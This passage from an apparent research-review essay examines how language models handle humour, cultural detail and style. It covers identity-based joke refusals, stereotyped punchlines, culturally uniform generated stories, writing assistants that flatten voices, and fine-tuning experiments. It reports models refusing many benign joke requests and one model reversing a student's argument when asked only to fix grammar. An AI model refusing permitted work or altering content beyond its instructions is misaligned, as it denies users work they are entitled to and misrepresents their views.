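| Straight person about a gay person | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Skinny person about a fat person | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
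| Software engineer about a janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so the typical gap is smaller. For the largest gap, Kim and colleagues write that models refused "up to 67.5% more often", but the figure is a difference in percentage points. Claude therefore refused at most 32.5% of the poor person's jokes about the wealthy, since its refusal rate for the wealthy person's jokes can't exceed 100%. This means it refused the wealthy person's jokes at least three times as often.

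Kim and colleagues' data suggest that refusals depend more on whom a joke is about than on who tells it, although they conclude that the models treat privileged speakers more harshly. Reversing the roles changes both the teller and the target, but they also sent requests that named only the target. For jokes between wealthy and poor people, adding the teller's identity made no significant difference in any model. With 80 requests per pair, an effect much above 15 points would probably have been significant. If so, more than half of Claude's 67.5-point difference must come from refusing jokes about poor people more often than jokes about wealthy people, regardless of who tells them.

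Gemini is an even clearer case. It was 21 points less likely to refuse a joke about a fat person when told that the teller was skinny. But it still refused a skinny person's jokes about fat people 21 points more often than a fat person's jokes about skinny people.

The teller's identity mattered most when it matched the target's. When the teller belonged to the group being joked about, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell by 45 points for jokes about fat people, 35 points for jokes about Black people and 34 points for jokes about White people. For every group, most of the models gave members more latitude to joke about their own group. The comedians' complaint therefore seems to apply less to these models than to those of 2023, at least when the request states who is telling the joke.

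Kim and colleagues also described one person telling another a joke, and asked models whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. The models judged a joke about Chinese people malicious 73.1% of the time when a White person told it to a Black person, compared with 44.3% when a Black person told it to a White person. Even when the jokes didn't mention any group, the models judged 46.2% of them malicious when an able-bodied person told them to a disabled person, compared with 21.4% when the roles were reversed.

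Kim and colleagues accept that models may treat speakers differently, because the same words can mean different things from different people, but they object that the models were confident on so little evidence and rarely chose "uncertain". Their objection seems fair, but people might make the same assumptions. Without human ratings of the same jokes, there is no way to know whether the models reflect a common human suspicion or amplify it.

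### Stereotypes in the punchline

In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied the jokes that models do write by having six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, supply punchlines for 10,000 joke setups from Reddit. The setups contained no stereotypes, but their original punchlines did. The researchers used one model to score how funny each joke was and others to detect stereotypes and toxicity.

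The humour scorer, which was trained on Reddit votes, gave an average score of 0.834 to jokes without stereotypes, 0.869 to jokes with subtle ones and 0.891 to jokes with strong ones. The most toxic jokes scored 0.900, compared with 0.844 for jokes that weren't toxic. A general-purpose language model gave similar results, rating 80.9% of strongly stereotyped jokes "hilarious", compared with 68.7% of jokes without stereotypes.

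The averages from the Reddit-trained scorer include only the highest-scoring of five punchlines for each setup, so they compare jokes with different setups. Dogra and colleagues say the comparison is implicitly between punchlines to the same setup, which would suggest that the stereotypes themselves raised the scores. But some setups may lead to jokes that are both funnier and more stereotyped.

A breakdown for one model, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, raises another doubt:

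| Content of the joke | Average humour score |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 0.780 |
| Religious stereotype | 0.747 |
| Mentions a group without a stereotype | 0.746 |
| Stereotype about a profession | 0.678 |
| Mentions no such group | 0.669 |
| Racial stereotype | 0.612 |

Jokes that mentioned a group without using stereotypes did about as well as jokes with religious stereotypes, and jokes with racial stereotypes did worst. Some of the apparent reward for stereotypes may therefore be a reward for jokes about people.

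People's ratings weakly support the same conclusion as the automatic scores. Dogra and colleagues reused satirical headlines that ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had written for an earlier study, in which people had marked the funny ones. Stereotypes appeared in 21% of the 117 funny headlines and 13% of the 158 unfunny ones, which works out to 25 and 21 headlines. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

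The toxicity results are less reliable. The detector labelled about 82% of the original, serious news headlines toxic. For the Reddit jokes, one method classified 71% of the models' ordinary jokes as toxic and another classified 35%.

### How a model can refuse some jokes and stereotype in others

The two sets of results come from different models, but one model could behave both ways. Kim and colleagues' requests named the target, and half of them asked for an insult. A model can detect such a request before it writes anything, and once an answer begins with "I'm sorry", a joke is unlikely to follow. Dogra and colleagues' setups contained nothing to refuse, because the stereotype appeared only in the punchline, when the model was already partway through a joke.

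Refusals almost certainly come from post-training, since a base model just continues the text. If the sample answers decline to mock poor people, or raters prefer answers that decline, the model can learn to refuse such requests. Nobody has compared successive versions of one model to see whether the sample answers or the raters' preferences matter more. Grok's refusals depended much less on identity than those of the other models, which suggests that each company's post-training decisions also matter.

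When asked to judge the intentions behind jokes about an unrelated group, a different version of Grok 4 attributed malice about as unevenly as the other companies' models did. One explanation is that all five models learned who is likely to be hostile to whom from similar web text, while their developers trained them to follow different rules about when to refuse.

Stereotyped punchlines could also come from the pre-training corpus, which probably contains many jokes like the ones on Reddit. If a setup's original punchline relied on a stereotype, a model that reflected its training text would often write a similar one. When Dogra and colleagues told two models to finish the jokes without being offensive, the share with stereotypes fell from 61% to 52% for one model and from 61% to 44% for the other. They take the remaining stereotypes as a sign that stereotypes are built into what the models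 have learned about humour, though their choice of setups made stereotypes unusually likely.

Post-training could then amplify the habit if developers rewarded funniness with a scorer like this one. Strongly stereotyped jokes scored 0.057 higher than unstereotyped ones. With that gap as the unscaled reward difference and β at 0.1, the preference-training formula would multiply the odds of a strongly stereotyped joke against an unstereotyped one by exp(0.57), or about 1.8. Dogra and colleagues call this a "bias amplification loop", but they didn't train a model on the scores, so the loop is a prediction. It is believable, given that OpenAI accidentally rewarded goblins in its models' writing.

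A developer who trains a model to refuse hostile requests and, separately, to be funny could therefore end up with one that refuses to write a joke against poor people when asked but writes one when given an innocent setup. The models' avoidance of identity jokes in *Cards Against Humanity* may be a milder form of that refusal.

### Protection or imposition

The case for refusing is that many of these requests ask for jokes that can hurt people, such as one that attacks a janitor for being stupid. A chatbot can produce thousands of these jokes for people it knows nothing about, while a comedian performs for an audience that chose to come and has to answer to that audience if a joke goes wrong. On this view, it also makes sense to refuse some jokes more than their reversals, because a joke about the poor can reinforce a disadvantage and a joke about the wealthy can't. Comedians make a similar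 distinction between "punching up" at people with more power and "punching down" at people with less.

The comedians reply that minorities can use offensive material to fight back, and that a writer needs to see a bad joke before deciding whether to cut it. Mirowski and colleagues add that a single worldwide standard of harmlessness will reflect some people's norms more than others'. One comedian asked whose ethics the models were enforcing, and suspected those ethics were Western.

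Kim and colleagues' numbers support part of this complaint. On average, the four models other than Grok refused 73% of requests for a Christian's jokes about Muslims and 60% of requests for a Muslim's jokes about Christians. Half of the requests in each direction were benign, so even if the models refused every hostile request, they also refused at least 46% of the benign ones in the first case and 20% in the second. Models can protect people from demeaning jokes without refusing a lighthearted joke about someone's funny habits, although some of these requests could still have led to a stereotype.

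Jokes about one's own group are harder to handle, because the same words can be affectionate from one person and cruel from another. Models are more lenient towards such jokes, which is a reasonable compromise, but a chatbot can't check who is asking. Anyone can claim to be disabled to get a joke about disabled people, while a disabled comedian who would rather not disclose their disability to a technology company may be refused. Mirowski and colleagues also suggest that people might not accept a reclaimed slur from a model at all, since the model can't belong to the group.

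They propose letting communities set the norms for models that their own members use, and some of the comedians wanted to control the filters themselves. This would address the objection that one group's norms govern everyone's jokes. But members of the same community would still have to settle their own disagreements, since a gay comedian and a gay audience member may disagree about the same joke. It would also do little for people outside the community who are the targets of its jokes.

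## Whose culture and viewpoint the writing takes for granted

When asked for a Norwegian story, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, usually gives the heroine a name like Freya or Astrid. She lives near a fjord or a mountain and saves her village by bringing its people together. The names and scenery are cultural details. The plot, in which one person reunites a community, is a form of storytelling that may be common in some countries and rare in others. The story also conveys the attitude that tradition is good and quarrels end in agreement. A model can get a country's details right and still use a plot that people there seldom tell, so checking the details reveals little about the form or attitude.

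### Cultural details and the training text

A model's writing may contain too little of a culture because its training text did too. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested this with 58,086 names, foods, places and other items associated with Arab or Western culture. They took sentences in which only an Arab item made sense, such as one about visiting an Arab city, and checked how often a model gave a Western item a higher probability. In nearly all cases, the models favoured Western items more when the sentences were in Arabic than when they were translated into English.

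In another test, the models read a passage and picked out the place, name or food it mentioned. Llama 3.3 70B had much more trouble with Arab places and women's names than with Western ones, but only in Arabic:

| Item | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 81% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Women's names | 63% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
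| Sports clubs | 69% | 79% | 93% | 96% |
| Food | 84% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| Drinks | 83% | 78% | 99% | 98% |

Rarity explains some of the errors. Models often did badly on items that appeared fewer than ten times in mC4, a public collection of web text that Naous and Xu used because the models' own training data isn't public. But they also did badly on Arab items that appeared more than a million times. Many of these are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped", while "lasagna" in Arabic script only means lasagna. Even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on common place names that are also ordinary words, while most models got close to 90% on other common place names.

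Items that are also common words in Persian, Urdu and other languages written in Arabic script caused similar problems. Items that the model processes as a single token did too, because the token is the same whichever meaning the writer intended. More Arabic training text would therefore fix only some of the errors.

Which Arabic text developers add also matters. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), the study that Naous and Xu built on, compared six Arabic corpora and found that Wikipedia was the most Western-centred, mostly because so many of its articles are about Western subjects. Local news and Twitter posts were the least Western-centred. A quality filter that uses Wikipedia as a model of good writing could therefore make an Arabic corpus more Western.

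These results support the argument's third premise, that models' preferences come from their training text, but how often something appears in that text only partly explains those preferences. The tests also involved single words, and a model that recognises the word makloube may still never include the dish in a story.

### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, looked at whole plots. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using requests such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". (They added "potential" because early tests without it often produced summaries of existing novels.)

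Most of the stories they read have the same outline. The main character lives in a small town or village, or returns to one from the city. The community is losing touch with its traditions or faces a threat such as a developer. The main character revives it by organising a festival or something similar. In one Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones learn traditional dances. The American stories are full of trains, and 23 of the 50 have titles beginning "The Last Train". In the Norwegian stories, the heroine meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and 20 of the 50 are called "The Whispering Pines".

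Rettberg and Wigers point out that Norway's best-known folktales do almost the opposite. The hero, Askeladden, leaves home, defeats his opponents with simple tricks and wins a princess and half a kingdom. He never thinks of going back, and he doesn't organise a festival.

The study's evidence that the plot recurs is stronger than its evidence that the plot is American. Rettberg and Wigers compare it to the films of the Hallmark Channel, citing a *New York Times* analysis which found that in 40% of 424 films the heroine returns to her small hometown. But Hallmark films are romances, and the generated stories contain almost no romance. Other literatures also have stories about going home. In Lu Xun's *My Old Home*, from 1921, a man returns to the Chinese town of his childhood, finds that he and his old friend can no longer talk as equals, and leaves again. If anything in the generated stories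 is American, it may be the cheerful ending.

GPT-4o-mini might also tend to write this plot whatever the country, as several other models tend to write about lighthouses. The prompt could have encouraged it too, since a request for a "Norwegian story" may sound like one for a story about Norwegian heritage. Rettberg and Wigers say they can't rule out an effect of the prompt. They read only some of the 11,800 stories. They studied those for Norway, the United States, Palestine and Israel closely and sampled many other countries, finding little new after the first ten stories from each.

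### Seventeen clay pots

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, tested whether naming a culture changes how a model presents an idea. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor. Some prompts asked for a metaphor grounded in the culture of the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, and others named no culture. The prompt told the model to avoid clichés and shallow stereotypes. They collected 20 metaphors in English for each combination of culture and concept.

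For death in India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot shattering and the air inside rejoining the sky. For death in China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The metaphors for success in India were much more varied and included stepwells, hand-loomed textiles and musical training. Naming a culture can therefore make a model's writing narrower than not naming one, but this depends on the concept.

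Chang, Qu and Li conclude that the model often puts a dominant Western way of thinking into local expressions. The clay pot is a poor example of this, because both the image and the idea behind it come from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. The model's mistake was using one Indian idea about death nearly every time.

They also measured whether the metaphors written with no culture named were closer to the American ones than to those of the other four countries. Of 20 comparisons, six favoured the United States, two favoured another country (Japan for success and Brazil for freedom), and 12 showed no significant difference. The five clearest results all favoured the United States, but concerned only time and death. The results for death are hard to interpret, because a set almost entirely of clay pots will be far from nearly any varied set of metaphors. This is some evidence of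 an American default in one model for some subjects.

### Why local names can produce a stereotype

People rarely label their own culture when they write for each other. A novelist in Bergen has no reason to call a book "a Norwegian story" or explain that Norway has fjords, but someone writing a cruise website for Americans does. Suppose that 5% of the stories Norwegians write for other Norwegians mention a fjord, compared with 60% of the English texts that contain the words "Norwegian story". A model that reflected its training text would then put a fjord in 60% of the stories it wrote when asked for a "Norwegian story". It would reproduce the stereotype without amplifying it, because the request uses a phrase found in text written for outsiders.

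Rettberg and Wigers describe this as seeing countries from outside. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini associates fjords with the film *Frozen* and with cruises, while a model trained on a local newspaper might associate them with ferries, bridges and fishing. They didn't test these associations, but some details in the stories look like an outsider's. Freya is a very rare name in Norway today, and forests of towering pines don't usually grow beside fjords.

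Changing the name and scenery also leaves most of the choices in a story unchanged. A local viewpoint affects what a character finds embarrassing, which relatives have a say in a marriage, and what the narrator leaves unexplained. If the model handles these the same way for every country, a heroine named Freya will behave just like the heroine of an American story.

Models often get cultural details wrong even when they know the relevant facts. For *TALES* (2025), Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues recruited 108 people from 71 regions of India to check 540 stories that six models wrote in English and Indian languages. The participants marked problems in 88% of the stories. Some were clichés or oversimplifications, and others were errors. In an earlier round, for example, a participant objected to a story in which khakhra, a ready-to-eat snack from Gujarat, was a freshly cooked breakfast. The researchers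 then turned the marked problems into questions, and the models answered 76.9% of them correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages.

Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most of the problems arise because the models fail to use knowledge they have. The English result fits this, but in the Indian languages the models got two answers in five wrong, which is a substantial gap in knowledge. The 88% also includes problems that aren't cultural, such as bad grammar and illogical plots. Readers looking for mistakes would probably also find some in stories by authors from another part of India.

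A label for an author's identity can have a similar effect to a label for a country. In *The social AI author*, Roland, So and Long (2025) simulated 101 authors based on real writers in the United States. A contrast between Black and white authors dominated the results, flattening the differences within each group and leaving little room for other kinds of identity. Changing the prompts reduced the emphasis on race, but often removed race from the writing altogether. Neither result resembles the work of a novelist for whom being Black matters in some scenes and not in others.

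More detailed descriptions can at least make the writing more varied. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), the average similarity between opening chapters was 0.682 when the prompt was a basic request for a literary novel and 0.580 when the prompts included individual authors' biographies. But a biography also gives the model places, jobs and family history to use, so the chapters could become less alike without gaining a more convincing point of view.

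### Taking no side

GPT-4o-mini's stories for Palestine and Israel show how a text can include a conflict and still soften it. In one Palestinian story, Israeli soldiers with batons attack a group of young men near an olive grove, and the village responds with peaceful marches, tree planting and a festival. The Israeli stories tend to have vaguer opponents, such as masked people who want to destroy an artwork or a developer who wants to build hotels. Many of the Israeli stories are about friendship between Jewish and Arab characters. In both sets, characters usually respond to hostility with art, storytelling and community events.

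Rettberg and Wigers think this blandness probably comes both from averaging over the training text and from deliberate filtering and safety training, but they can't separate the two effects. The refusal scores they cite come from OpenAI's report on its o-series reasoning models, a series that doesn't include GPT-4o-mini.

Essays that people write with a model can also avoid taking a position. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who wrote alone. For example, if 40% of the solo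 essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The experiment is weaker evidence of cause and effect than its random assignment suggests. Only 27 of the 55 people with access relied heavily on the model, and they did so by choice. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be more likely both to let a model write the essay and to submit a neutral one. The other 28 used the model lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people writing alone. Abdulhai and colleagues also give two p-values for the increase, 0.017 and 0.036. Still, the heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone.

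The study's second experiment avoids the problem of choice. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each of which the student had revised using an expert's comments. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same first drafts, usually with the same comments. Measured with embeddings, the students' changes were small and went in many directions, while the models' changes were larger and went in nearly the same direction.

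Abdulhai and colleagues describe this direction as support for self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready.

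Examples like this show that a model can change an argument without being asked to, but not how often this happens. The shared direction could be mostly stylistic, because embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models added many adjectives and cut the number of pronouns by 31 to 56%, and losing "I" and "my" makes an essay less personal whichever side it takes.

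The models' attitude isn't always neutral. GPT-4o-mini's users produced more neutral essays about money, but the revised essays about cars seem to have become more enthusiastic. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to a language model. The models' reviews gave scores about a point higher and put less weight on whether a paper was clear or important. Reviewers who used a model may have differed from those who didn't, but both groups reviewed the same papers.

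### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether a writing assistant affects people from two countries differently. The participants were 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without the assistant. The rest saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could press a key to accept them.

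GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. For public figures, its first suggestion never matched the person an Indian participant eventually wrote about. The suggestions became more Indian once the text contained some Indian context.

Indian participants relied on the suggestions more, but both groups saved a similar amount of time:

| | Indian participants | American participants |
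|---|---|---|
| Average share of the text from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

A direct comparison of the time the suggestions saved found no significant difference between Americans and Indians (p = 0.34). Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless report that Americans gained more efficiency, based on words per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted. This measure doesn't subtract the speed at which people write without help, so a fast typist who accepts one suggestion scores high even if it saved no time. Americans were faster to begin with and accepted fewer suggestions, both of which raise the score.

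Agarwal and colleagues also argue that the suggestions suited Indians less well, because Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. They call this difference highly significant, but they calculated its significance from 100 overlapping resamples of the same 260 texts. With so few texts, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

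The evidence about style is stronger. The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without the assistant's suggestions and 0.54 with them. Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing to find out whose writing had changed. Suggestions moved Indian texts towards unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts towards unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small. Some of the difference between them may arise because Indians accepted more of the suggested text, so Americans who relied on the assistant as much might have changed more too.

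The suggestions also made a writer's country harder to identify with a classifier. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% overall, and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails alone. Always answering "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the emails. The emails didn't mention favourite foods or festivals, so the suggestions must have affected more than cultural details. This doesn't seem to be the result of correcting Indian participants' English, because grammatical errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

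The choice of subject changed much less. Three Indian participants wrote about sushi with suggestions and none did without them, while the share who wrote about Christmas was 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without. The differences were clearest in how participants described the same subject. One who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows. Another, with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but also "joyous celebrations" filled with "happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any festival. A participant writing about biryani without suggestions described the Malabar style, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices".

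These pairs come from different people, who may have wanted to say different things, but they illustrate how a writer can keep an Indian subject and lose some of the detail that another Indian reader would recognise. For example, a writer who calls biryani "aromatic" is introducing it to someone who has never eaten it.

### Other languages and Chinese-built models

Much of this evidence comes from requests in English, and Anglophone defaults may be a reasonable guess at what someone writing in English wants. A Norwegian story in English may well have foreign readers who need the fjords described. If this explains the bias, it should disappear when people ask in their own language.

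Changing the language doesn't reliably improve cultural details. The models that Naous and Xu tested favoured Western items more in Arabic than in English, and Bhagat and colleagues' annotators found more problems in stories written in Indian languages that have less training text. The objection still partly holds for plots. Most of the stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote for France, Germany and Indonesia are in French, German and Indonesian, but the stories that Rettberg and Wigers read most closely were ones they had collected in English.

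Answers to survey questions depend more on the language of the question, at least for some models. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave six models Geert Hofstede's questionnaire for comparing national cultures, which scores six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They added up the gaps between a model's scores and a country's, so a smaller total means a closer match. Asking in Chinese instead of English brought the models 15.2% closer to China on average, and asking in English but telling them to answer as someone from China brought them 29.8% closer. GPT-4.1 matched China closely when asked in Chinese without that instruction, with a total of 89.25.

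Two versions of DeepSeek, from a Chinese company, were closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations of language and instruction. In English, DeepSeek-V3 had a total gap of 68.5 from the United States, the smallest of any model. A developer's nationality therefore doesn't determine which country its model resembles. However, Luther and Brown asked what "the average person" feels, to make sure the models would answer, so the results may reflect the models' description of an average person more than the attitudes they express as their own.

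*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used a different test and reached a different conclusion about Chinese models. It estimated models' values on Hofstede's dimensions from their responses to debate statements. Taken together, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen closely reflected Chinese values, although DeepSeek was an outlier on some dimensions, including indulgence. One suggested explanation is that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind.

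Moral judgements also vary with the subject. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had DeepSeek and four American models rate people's behaviour in dilemmas, with higher scores meaning more acceptable. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than the American models about dilemmas involving institutions (2.36 against 2.84) but more lenient about personal ones (2.12 against 1.79). In English, it was only slightly stricter about institutions. The study suggests that DeepSeek's Mandarin training included moderation of particular topics. That would be a rule from post-training rather than a general Chinese outlook. The leniency about personal dilemmas mostly disappeared in a companion study with different model versions and scenarios.

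Unlike these three tests, *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) involved stories. People rated how well models continued passages from culturally significant literature in the local language. A Llama model adapted for Norwegian scored only 1.5 for cultural fit in Norwegian, and one adapted for Thai scored 3.0 in Thai, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4o. Both adapted models have only 8 billion parameters, so they may have been too weak to use what they had learned about local culture. HyperClovaX, a Korean model, did well in Norwegian as well as in Korean.

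## Whether different training text or instructions change the taste

If a model's taste comes from its training text, changing the text should change the taste. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning a trained model on a small collection of texts. They can also change only the instructions. If new instructions are enough to change the writing, the model had already learned other ways to write, and its usual style is only a default.

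Neither experiment can show where the original taste came from. A model that stops writing about lighthouses after training on crime novels could have picked up the habit at any earlier stage of training.

### Thirty novelists

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested both training text and instructions on the same task. Twenty-eight writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each passage, the writers and models got the same instructions, with 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

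For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works:

1. They bought the books as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage.
3. They trained the copy to write the passage when given the description and the author's name.
4. They then gave it the description of a passage that they had kept out of its training text.

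Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They judged which was better written and which came closer to the author's style. For the style question, they also saw the author's real passage. The expert readers were the MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people from the US and UK.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | AI chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | AI chosen |
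|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. These ratios are easy to misread, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is

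$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts chose the AI passage a little under three times as often as the human one. The percentages for prompted AI in the table come from this formula. When the AI was prompted, the experts chose the human passages about two and a half to three times as often as the AI ones, though Chakrabarty and colleagues describe these verdicts as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing.

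Fine-tuning clearly changed the style. It also improved the experts' opinion of the quality, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from about 52% to 63%. The two sets of figures cover different authors and models, but comparing author by author gives similar results. The share of readers choosing the AI passage rose for 29 of the 30 authors on style, by a median of 34 percentage points, and for 24 on quality, by a median of 13.

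The design gave the fine-tuned models one advantage, because they had trained on an author's complete works while the human writers had 20 excerpts. The result is also less certain than the number of readers suggests, because it depends on only 30 AI-written passages, one from each model.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of AI mannerisms, especially clichés. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. But the density of clichés accounted for only 16.4% of the link between a passage's detection score and its unpopularity with expert readers.

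Fine-tuning used little text. The median cost of fine-tuning and generation was $81 per author, which implies about 3 million training tokens at the study's prices. Olmo 3's pre-training run was nearly two million times as long. Authors with more published work also didn't get better imitations. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly brought out ways of writing that GPT-4o had already learned, perhaps from the same novels. A useful control would be to train a copy on Rushdie and ask it to imitate Atwood. If its passages improved nearly as much as those of a copy trained on Atwood, the main benefit of fine-tuning would be losing the chatbot's style, not gaining Atwood's.

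The experiment supports the argument's third premise for prose, because new text changed the same model's style. It can't show whether the new text also changed the model's taste in plots, because the instructions specified what happens in each passage.

### One comedian

Fine-tuning on a comedian's jokes had a much worse result. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,000 jokes written by two larger models. The larger models wrote in six personas, including a cynic, an absurdist and a neurotic, and a model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, picked the best ten of 24 jokes for each prompt. This training moved the Qwen model from 14th to third in a ranking of 15 models, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Further training on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli then lowered its rating from 1083.9 to 653.1. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the earlier version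 would win about 92% of direct comparisons.

Ajayi and Mitra explain the fall by saying that stand-up comedians write for live delivery, so their jokes make poor training text for written humour. The ratings in their full results tables suggest another explanation:

| Test and model judge | Before Eli's jokes | After Eli's jokes | Original Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 varied prompts, Llama | 1128 | 666 | 643 |
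| 400 varied prompts, Qwen | 1132 | 683 | 703 |
| 50 news headlines, Llama | 1140 | 722 | 673 |
| 50 news headlines, Qwen | 1194 | 833 | 713 |

All four rows show a large fall, though none contains the two headline figures. In three of them, the comedian model is within 50 points of the original Qwen model. Eli's jokes may have erased what the model had learned from the 12,000 jokes without teaching it much of Eli's style.

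The sample jokes fit this explanation. All five are riddles, such as "Why did the Twitter bird refuse to trade stocks?" This structure is closer to ChatGPT's scarecrow joke than to stand-up, though Ajayi and Mitra call it typical of stand-up. A larger Qwen model also wrote a similar riddle about Denzel Washington, which the judge ranked last of 24 jokes on the same headline. For Eli's jokes, the paper cites a page of topical humour in the "writings" section of his website. If the jokes came from there, they should have suited a test about news headlines better than a transcript of a live routine would.

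Another problem is that Llama, one of the judges, had chosen the jokes in the earlier training set, so the model trained on them had learned to write jokes that Llama in particular would rate highly. Qwen 2.5 72B, which had no part in choosing the training jokes, also rated the comedian model much lower, but the human evaluation didn't include the comedian model. The test also measured general funniness and didn't check whether the new jokes resembled Eli's, as readers had to do for the novelists' style. A model could therefore acquire a comedian's taste perfectly and still score lower.

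Ajayi and Mitra conclude that their AI-written jokes are better training text than human-written ones. But they compared 12,000 selected jokes by two models with 998 jokes by one man, Eli. Training the same model on 998 AI-written jokes, with the same settings, would show how much of the fall came from Eli's jokes and how much from using any small, narrow dataset.

### Asking for answers with their probabilities

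Instructions can change a model's writing without any new training text. Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks for several answers at once and a probability for each. In a typical prompt, the user asks for five short stories about a bear, sampled at random from all the stories the model might write. In a variant, the user asks only for stories with a probability below 10%.

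The method relies on each kind of request having its own most typical answer. A request for a joke about coffee gets the most typical coffee joke, while a request for five jokes gets a typical list of five different ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that when the request also mentions probabilities, the typical answer is a spread of possibilities like the one the model learned in pre-training.

They tested this with the names of US states. When asked directly for a state, models kept naming California and Texas. When asked for a probability distribution over the states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appeared in RedPajama, an open pre-training corpus. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was 0.12, where zero means they are identical. Stories are harder to test this way because a model can list all 50 states but can't list every possible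 story about a bear.

Verbalized sampling still made creative writing more varied. By an embedding-based measure, its poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests. For the opening "Without a goodbye," direct requests produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one about a friend who emails to say he is moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out and one about a DJ who collapses during a song.

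People also rated pairs of texts for variety, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

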